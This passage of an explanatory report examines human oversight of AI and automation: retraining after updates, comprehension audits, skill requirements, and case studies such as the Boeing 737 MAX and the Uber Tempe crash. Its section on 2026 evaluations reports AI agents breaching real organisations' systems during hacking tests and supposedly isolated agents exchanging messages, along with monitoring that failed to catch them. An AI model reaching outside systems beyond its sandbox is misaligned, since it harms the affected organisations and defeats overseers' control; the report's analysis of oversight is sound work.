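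Employers can give overseers new training whenever the AI system changes. They often skip this training when an update makes the system more accurate, because the system then appears to need less oversight.

In experiments reported in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found that an update that improved an AI system's overall accuracy could make the person and the system perform worse together. People who work with an AI system learn when to trust it. If an update introduces errors in cases the system used to get right, people will go on trusting it in those cases.

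The hospital can find such cases by running the old and new versions of the detector on the same archived scans. Suppose the old version misses 70 bleeds and the new one misses 50, including 20 that the old one caught. The update is an improvement, but radiologists have no experience of the detector failing on those 20 scans. They should practise on those scans before the new version goes live. If the two versions make much the same errors, a short note may be enough.

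Aviation has a well-established way of deciding how much retraining people need. In the United States, a pilot needs a type rating as well as a licence to fly any large or jet-powered aircraft. She earns the rating by showing that she can fly that type. When a manufacturer produces a new variant of the same type, pilots may need only differences training, which covers what has changed. The regulator grades this training from level A, where pilots can read about the changes on their own, to level E, where they must practise in a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

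A similar scale for the bleeding detector could range from a written note when a button moves to a full retest when a new version makes different errors. If only one of four updates a year justified a full retest, the hospital with 12 radiologists would need 348 seeded errors a year instead of nearly 1,400.

The savings depend on grading the change correctly, which did not happen with the Boeing 737 MAX. A vendor has a commercial reason to describe its update as minor, because customers dislike retraining. The hospital should therefore grade the update from its own trial run and treat the vendor's description as a starting point.

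Airlines have used type ratings and differences training for decades, so the approach is workable. It is harder to say how much safety it adds, because aircraft, simulators and procedures improved over the same period. Bansal and colleagues provide experimental evidence of the problem that retraining after updates is meant to solve, but did not test a graded retraining scheme like this one.

### Practising without the AI system

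Retraining after updates will not help a radiologist who has stopped searching scans for herself. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* proposes that employers require people who work with AI to practise regularly without it. The model is again aviation, where pilots have to keep up their flying skills despite the autopilot. The piece offers no evidence that this works for people who oversee AI.

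Research on pilots gives some idea of what to practise. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If the same is true of radiologists, they would gain more from practice in deciding whether a doubtful scan shows a bleed than from practice in operating the display.

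The main drawback of practising without AI is that patients may lose its benefits. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software than without it, so they could miss some patients' polyps if they switched it off for practice. Practising on archived cases avoids this but takes staff away from their patients.

A less burdensome option is to hide the detector's marks until the radiologist has recorded her first impression, which also guards against anchoring. Patients still benefit from the detector, and she practises on every scan. If recording the impression takes 30 seconds and she reads 20 scans a shift, this adds 10 minutes. In an emergency, the hospital would need to let her see the marks immediately.

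The hospital could also use these first impressions to check whether she is losing her skill. Suppose she begins by finding 90% of bleeds unaided and later finds only 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the hospital would need about 200 bleeds from each period. At the trauma centre, where she would see about three bleeds a shift, collecting them would take roughly 70 shifts per period. As with any monitoring at work, the figures would leave out bleeds that nobody found.

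If Pedersen and colleagues are right that the Polish decline disappears once doctors stop using the software, regular breaks from it might help maintain skills. But their trial did not compare doctors who took such breaks with doctors who used the software continuously, so it can't show how often people would need to practise without the software or for how long.

### Comprehension audits

In companies that develop AI, many people no longer do the work they are responsible for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors regularly check whether the people responsible still understand it. The process has six stages:

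1. The auditors learn about the company's systems and methods, much as a new engineer would.
2. They follow its experiments, releases and code changes, and watch for signs that people are checking less.
3. They select a piece of work to audit, either at random or because it seems important or risky.
4. They question the people responsible, without letting them use AI to produce the answers, and grade their understanding.
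5. The company corrects any problems or appeals against the grade.
6. The auditors analyse trends across their audits, recommend changes and revise the grading rules.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff have to explain how the work is designed, what the code does, why they made particular choices and how the work can fail. They must also understand the results well, but don't have to explain AI model behaviour that nobody in the field understands. The team passes if, for each important aspect, at least one member can answer adequately. Auditors give short notice to discourage cramming, and judge what staff understood when they approved the work.

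After a failed audit, the company must immediately pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until it has corrected the problem. Repeated failures can lead to the suspension of a whole unit's authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues also suggest that when an expert on an important system leaves, the remaining staff should have about two months to learn what that person knew if they want to keep building on the work.

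The auditors could check only a sample of the work. If the staff would fail on 25% of it, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, 45 audits would have a 90% chance. The method is therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding a single dangerous component that nobody understands.

Bodkin and colleagues cite their analysis of public code from 224 organisations as evidence that human attention is already declining. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on code with detectable AI involvement as on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other code. But the typical regular contributor was also submitting 183% more code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments while the amount of code grew that much, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its early 2024 level.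 So the decline may reflect people spreading the same effort over more code rather than trying less hard. Each line still gets less scrutiny, but the figures don't show whether reviewers have become less skilled.

Nobody has yet used comprehension audits in a real company, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding the company's work on onboarding and access. Auditors would grade separately at first, and one aim is for them to agree on at least 90% of the ratings. The pilot could test whether the method is practical and consistent. But if the auditors found few gaps, the pilot could not show whether staff understood their work well or the audits had missed gaps in their understanding.

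It is also unclear how well the ability to explain a system predicts the ability to catch its errors. A researcher who cannot explain how her code works is in a poor position to oversee it, so failing an audit is informative. Passing is less informative, because students in the spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues still followed wrong advice after proving that they could diagnose faults. Conversely, a good radiologist might fail such an audit because her skill is tacit. The hospital could borrow the idea by asking its radiologists to explain some recent decisions to overrule the detector, but it would still need the test with seeded errors to know how many bleeds they find.

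## How incomplete skill requirements contribute to failures

A gap in a list of skills causes harm only when other things also go wrong. If a hospital forgets to list scans taken after surgery, its patients may still be unharmed, because the detector may work on those scans or a second radiologist may read them. Critics of oversight policies argue that relying on overseers makes those other failures more likely, because managers who trust overseers feel less need for other precautions.

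### From a gap in the list to a missed bleed

For the bleeding detector, the proposed chain of events would run as follows:

1. The hospital justifies using the detector on the assumption that radiologists will catch the bleeds it misses.
2. The skill requirement omits something they need for this, such as knowing that the detector does badly on scans taken after surgery.
3. The course and the exam follow the requirement, so they omit it too.
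4. Managers read the certificate as proof that its holders can catch the detector's mistakes.
5. Because they trust the radiologists, managers drop another safeguard, such as a second reading of scans that raised no alarm.
6. A patient has a bleed after surgery, the detector does not flag it, and the radiologist signs the report as normal.

The fifth step can leave patients worse off even if the training works. Suppose that radiologists catch 70 of every 100 bleeds the detector misses, and a second reader catches 24 of the remaining 30, so six go unreported. Training then raises the radiologists' figure to 90, but the hospital stops the second readings because the radiologists are now certified, so ten go unreported. If the second reader had caught only half of the remaining 30, the same change would have reduced the number unreported from 15 to ten. The effect of certification therefore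 depends partly on which checks the hospital drops because of it.

To attribute an accident to an incomplete skill requirement, an investigator must show both that the requirement omitted a needed skill and that the overseer had the other conditions for effective oversight, such as time and working controls. Without those conditions, having the missing skill would have made no difference.

### Green on false security

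Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments often rely on overseers in this way. He examined 41 policy documents, including 23 laws or bills. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, while others call for human discretion or for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines what "meaningful" oversight is. Green claims that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies nevertheless make officials and the public feel safe about using flawed algorithms.

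Green cites police in London who believed that matches from a facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. By contrast, American judges often override software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and Green reports that this usually makes outcomes worse.

Green's main example of false security is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consider, when sentencing, scores from COMPAS, a tool that assesses the risk a defendant poses. It was worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings with the scores and relied on judges' discretion. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough to use at all. The spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues also suggests that warnings alone are a weak safeguard.

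Better training would not fully answer Green's objection. He expects it to reduce some problems, but points out that agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than people, then ask people to check the predictions. He also argues that excellent overseers could make an unjust system harder to oppose. If police should not use facial recognition, officers who are good at rejecting false matches do not solve the problem.

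Green's second claim has less direct evidence than his first. Court rulings and policy documents show that officials cite human oversight when they defend an algorithm, but not how many would have rejected the algorithm without that oversight. An agency that wanted to save money might have found another justification. Green also defines human oversight as judgment at the moment of a particular decision, so his criticism applies to the radiologist more than to the safety officer.

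His remedy would test the initial assumption before an agency uses an algorithm for an important decision. The agency would have to justify the algorithm's use in writing, provide evidence that people can oversee it, and obtain approval after a public review. A hospital could apply the same rule by running its test with seeded errors before it buys the detector.

### Elish on misplaced blame

After an accident, people often blame the person closest to the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

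One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, and the display the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also put off dealing with a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks.

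Certification can encourage this kind of blame. Under the rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot appears to be the only part of the system that failed.

Investigators sometimes blame the manufacturer rather than the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians' only sign of the overdoses was that patients reported pain. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault.

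If a hospital blames the radiologist for a missed bleed, it may retrain or dismiss her and never notice that its skill requirement didn't cover scans taken after surgery. But a hospital may also be too quick to blame the requirement, because a training course costs less than replacing the AI detector or hiring a second radiologist for the night shift.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, a flight-control function that pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS was conventional automation rather than AI, but the accidents show unusually clearly most of the steps that lead from incomplete skill requirements to failure.

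Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and quickly counteract it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The pilots in both accidents responded differently. They had to deal with several alerts at once, which Aerospace America reports can increase pilots' workload. Boeing had not tested the full combination of alerts before the aircraft entered service, and the rules had not required it to. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear instructions on how to account for multiple alerts.

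The training requirement then left out MCAS. In its final report on the first crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for the crew to respond. It also found that Boeing had judged it acceptable for MCAS to rely on a single sensor because it expected pilots to cope with a malfunction.

Commercial pressure helps to explain the omission. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and the group they deceived set the training requirements. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. On Boeing's account,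 the gap came from concealment rather than a careless job analysis. Even an excellent analyst would have struggled to list a skill for handling a function whose workings the manufacturer concealed.

A better training requirement might have prevented the first crash. The day before, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moved the tail surface, and landed safely. They had not been trained on MCAS either, but a third pilot in the cockpit helped them. Pilots could therefore recover from the fault, but it is unclear how much this crew's success was due to skill and how much to the extra person.

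The second crash is harder to attribute to missing knowledge. By then, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines about the fault and the procedure for handling it. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report indicates that the crew switched off the motor that moves the tail surface but could not move the surface by hand. Knowing the procedure was not enough, although practising it in a simulator might have helped them act sooner, before the aircraft was flying so fast.

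Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, and the FAA required simulator training. Because both changes were made together, it is impossible to tell from the later safety record how much the training helped. The design change seems more dependable because it makes pilots less likely to need the skill. The investigations support the claim that omitting MCAS from pilot training made the crews' task harder, but not that training alone would have prevented both crashes.

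### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the vehicle, the operator's training and the company's supervision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, in case the alarm was false, which gave the operator time to take over. If braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software would not brake hard to make it less severe. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about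 one second before the impact.

The operator's training had covered this kind of hazard. Uber's operators trained for at least three weeks in the classroom, on a closed course and on public roads. On the closed course, they practised with motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians, including jaywalkers. They had to pass a written test and a driving test, then get a mentor's approval. NTSB investigators concluded that neither her experience nor her knowledge of the driving system was a factor in the crash.

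She would probably also have had time to stop. The woman came into an attentive driver's normal field of view about 3.9 seconds before impact. At 44 mph, the vehicle needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop, which left nearly two seconds to notice the woman and react.

People are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, according to the NTSB, and they get worse when failures are rare. A longer list of required skills would not have changed that for Uber's operators, and another lesson on phones seems unlikely to have helped. Uber added training on distraction and fatigue after the crash, so its earlier requirement arguably lacked attentiveness as a skill. But trainers had already covered the ban on phones, and operators were supposed to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. On the trip that ended in the crash, the operator still spent nearly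 a third of the time looking down, including 26.5 seconds without a break when she first drove the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

Closer supervision might have helped. Each vehicle had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Nine received more training and nine lost their jobs. Uber therefore knew that people who had passed its tests were using their phones, yet investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. The report does not establish whether the company trusted its training too much, as the chain predicts, or simply neglected supervision.

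Uber had also cut the number of people in each test vehicle from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road and the other recorded notable events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person after introducing a tablet that made recording easier. It told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test vehicles, which suggests pressure to test faster, though the NTSB does not list commercial pressure among the causes. Fortune (2019) reports that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving affiliate, used two people per vehicle. A second person in the Uber vehicle could have watched the road and would have made it harder for the operator to watch television.

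Uber had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's equipment. When British researchers recreated the crash with a standard Volvo of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In Uber's simulation, a later version of its software started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and prevented the crash. Neither the Volvo's braking system nor the later software would have required a more skilled operator.

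The Uber case only partly fits the chain. Uber had designed its system to rely on an attentive operator and had removed other safeguards, but there is little evidence that the operator lacked a skill that a better requirement would have ensured. The most useful change to the requirement might have been to assess attention during ordinary shifts instead of only at the end of training, though this would have worked only if supervisors had acted on the results.

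Elish cited the Tempe crash as a likely example of a moral crumple zone before the final report was available. The legal outcome followed the pattern she feared. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But the operator had more control over the outcome than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she could have put down her phone and braked. The NTSB found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause, and that Uber's risk assessment, supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed. That seems fairer than blaming only the operator or only Uber.

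### The AI evaluations of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two AI developers disclosed that AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of the agents' hacking abilities. These cases are closer to the oversight of modern AI than the two accidents are, but much less is publicly known about what the staff knew or did.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that dated back to April. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the evaluations were misconfigured. The person who set them up may not have known how to check whether the models could reach outside systems. Or they may have known but been in a hurry, or everyone may have thought someone else had checked. A skill requirement would help mainly in the first case.

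The other case concerns monitoring. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes how the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July during a test by OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The delay shows that monitoring failed to stop the attack in time, but not whether people overlooked a warning, lacked the authority to act on it or never received one.

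METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them all would not have been realistic, since one person would need over 190 hours even at ten seconds each. Monitoring on that scale requires software that alerts people to the few messages that matter, and a network that blocks the agents if nobody responds.

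A skill requirement could still be useful here, such as "skill in verifying that a test environment cannot reach outside systems." This skill is specific and observable, and an examiner could test it by planting a fault in a harmless practice environment. It belongs in the requirements for whoever sets up the evaluation, since the person watching the agents may have no reason to inspect the network. But even skilled people sometimes make mistakes, so it would be safer to have a second person check the configuration and to add a separate barrier that works even if the configuration is wrong.

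It would be a guess to say that a better skill requirement would have prevented either incident. A misconfigured test and a late discovery are not evidence of commercial pressure to release new models, and they don't show how many people were on duty. Both companies later paused some of their work, but that would have been sensible whether the cause was a missing skill, poor design or too few staff.

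### The case for imperfect frameworks

Accidents are a misleading guide to how well overseers perform, because the errors overseers catch rarely make the news. Suppose certified radiologists catch 90 of every 100 bleeds the detector misses, and would have caught only 70 without certification. The hospital's incident files would contain ten failures, all by certified radiologists, and no record of the 20 patients who benefited from the certification. Someone reading only those files might conclude that the certificate was worthless.

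The day before the first 737 MAX crash, for example, a crew controlled a potentially fatal fault and landed safely. They did not fully record what had happened, so neither the maintenance staff nor the next crew learned of it. Few people would have heard about their flight if the crash had not followed.

Other evidence suggests that overseers can succeed. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators identified automated systems' errors, but describe the research overall as mixed. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Elish acknowledges that aviation has become much safer as it has become more automated. Trained pilots contributed to that improvement, as did better aircraft and procedures.

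Defenders of skill frameworks can also argue that an incomplete requirement is better than none. It can exclude people who know nothing about the system, and it gives investigators something to correct. Because Uber had a defined training programme, investigators could compare it with what happened on the road and rule out some explanations. Getting rid of the certificates might not end false security, since a hospital manager who could no longer rely on a radiologist's certificate might trust the radiologist's seniority instead.

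This defence is persuasive as long as the other safeguards stay in place, but it is weaker if a certificate becomes the reason for removing them, as in the example of the second reader. A hospital can avoid this problem by keeping second readings until it has measured how many bleeds its certified radiologists find without a second reader. The argument about unseen successes is also limited. Overseers may catch many errors, but if nobody counts them, they are not evidence that a framework works.

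### What incident reports would need to record

There is little direct evidence that incomplete skill requirements cause harm in AI deployments. None of the three cases involves an AI system in ordinary service. The 737 MAX carried passengers but did not use AI, the Uber vehicle was still under development, and the 2026 incidents happened during evaluations. Laboratory studies show that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught an error, but not that managers who trust certificates then remove safeguards.

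Better incident reports could help distinguish a missing skill from other causes. The table shows what a hospital would need to record after a missed bleed.

| Record | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The skill requirement and test results in force at the time | Whether the list covered scans taken after surgery, and how the radiologist scored on them | Was the skill missing from the list, or from the person? |
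| What the overseer could see and do | The images and marks on her screen, how long she had, and whether she could override the detector | Could anyone have caught the error? |
| Staffing and workload | Scans waiting, hours into the shift, and colleagues available | Did she have a fair chance to use her skill? |
| Safeguards removed earlier, and why | The minutes of the meeting that ended second readings | Did managers rely on the certificate? |
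| How other overseers do on the same case | Results when colleagues read the scan without knowing its history | Is this one person's lapse, or a gap they share? |
| Errors caught in the same period | The number of unflagged bleeds that radiologists reported | How often does oversight succeed? |

Most hospitals would find the fourth row the hardest to complete. A manager who ended second readings because the radiologists were certified may never have written down that reason, and after an accident she has an incentive not to disclose it. The hospital could require a written justification whenever it removes a safeguard, so the record exists before an accident.

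The other rows would allow comparisons between hospitals. Suppose radiologists overlook 20% of unflagged bleeds at hospitals whose skill requirements omit a known weakness of the detector, and 10% at hospitals whose requirements include it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 200 unflagged bleeds from each group of hospitals. At the rates used earlier, a trauma centre that scans 250 patients a week would produce 200 in a little over a year. Researchers would also have to allow for other differences between the hospitals, because a hospital that writes careful skill requirements may also be careful about staffing.

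People will record all this honestly only if it is reasonably safe. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages from the accident. But a hospital that reports a serious incident under the AI Act is reporting to a regulator that may act against it, so its lawyers will probably prefer a short report. Regulators could ask for the fuller record separately and promise not to use it for penalties, though harmed patients may reasonably object if that also keeps the record from them.
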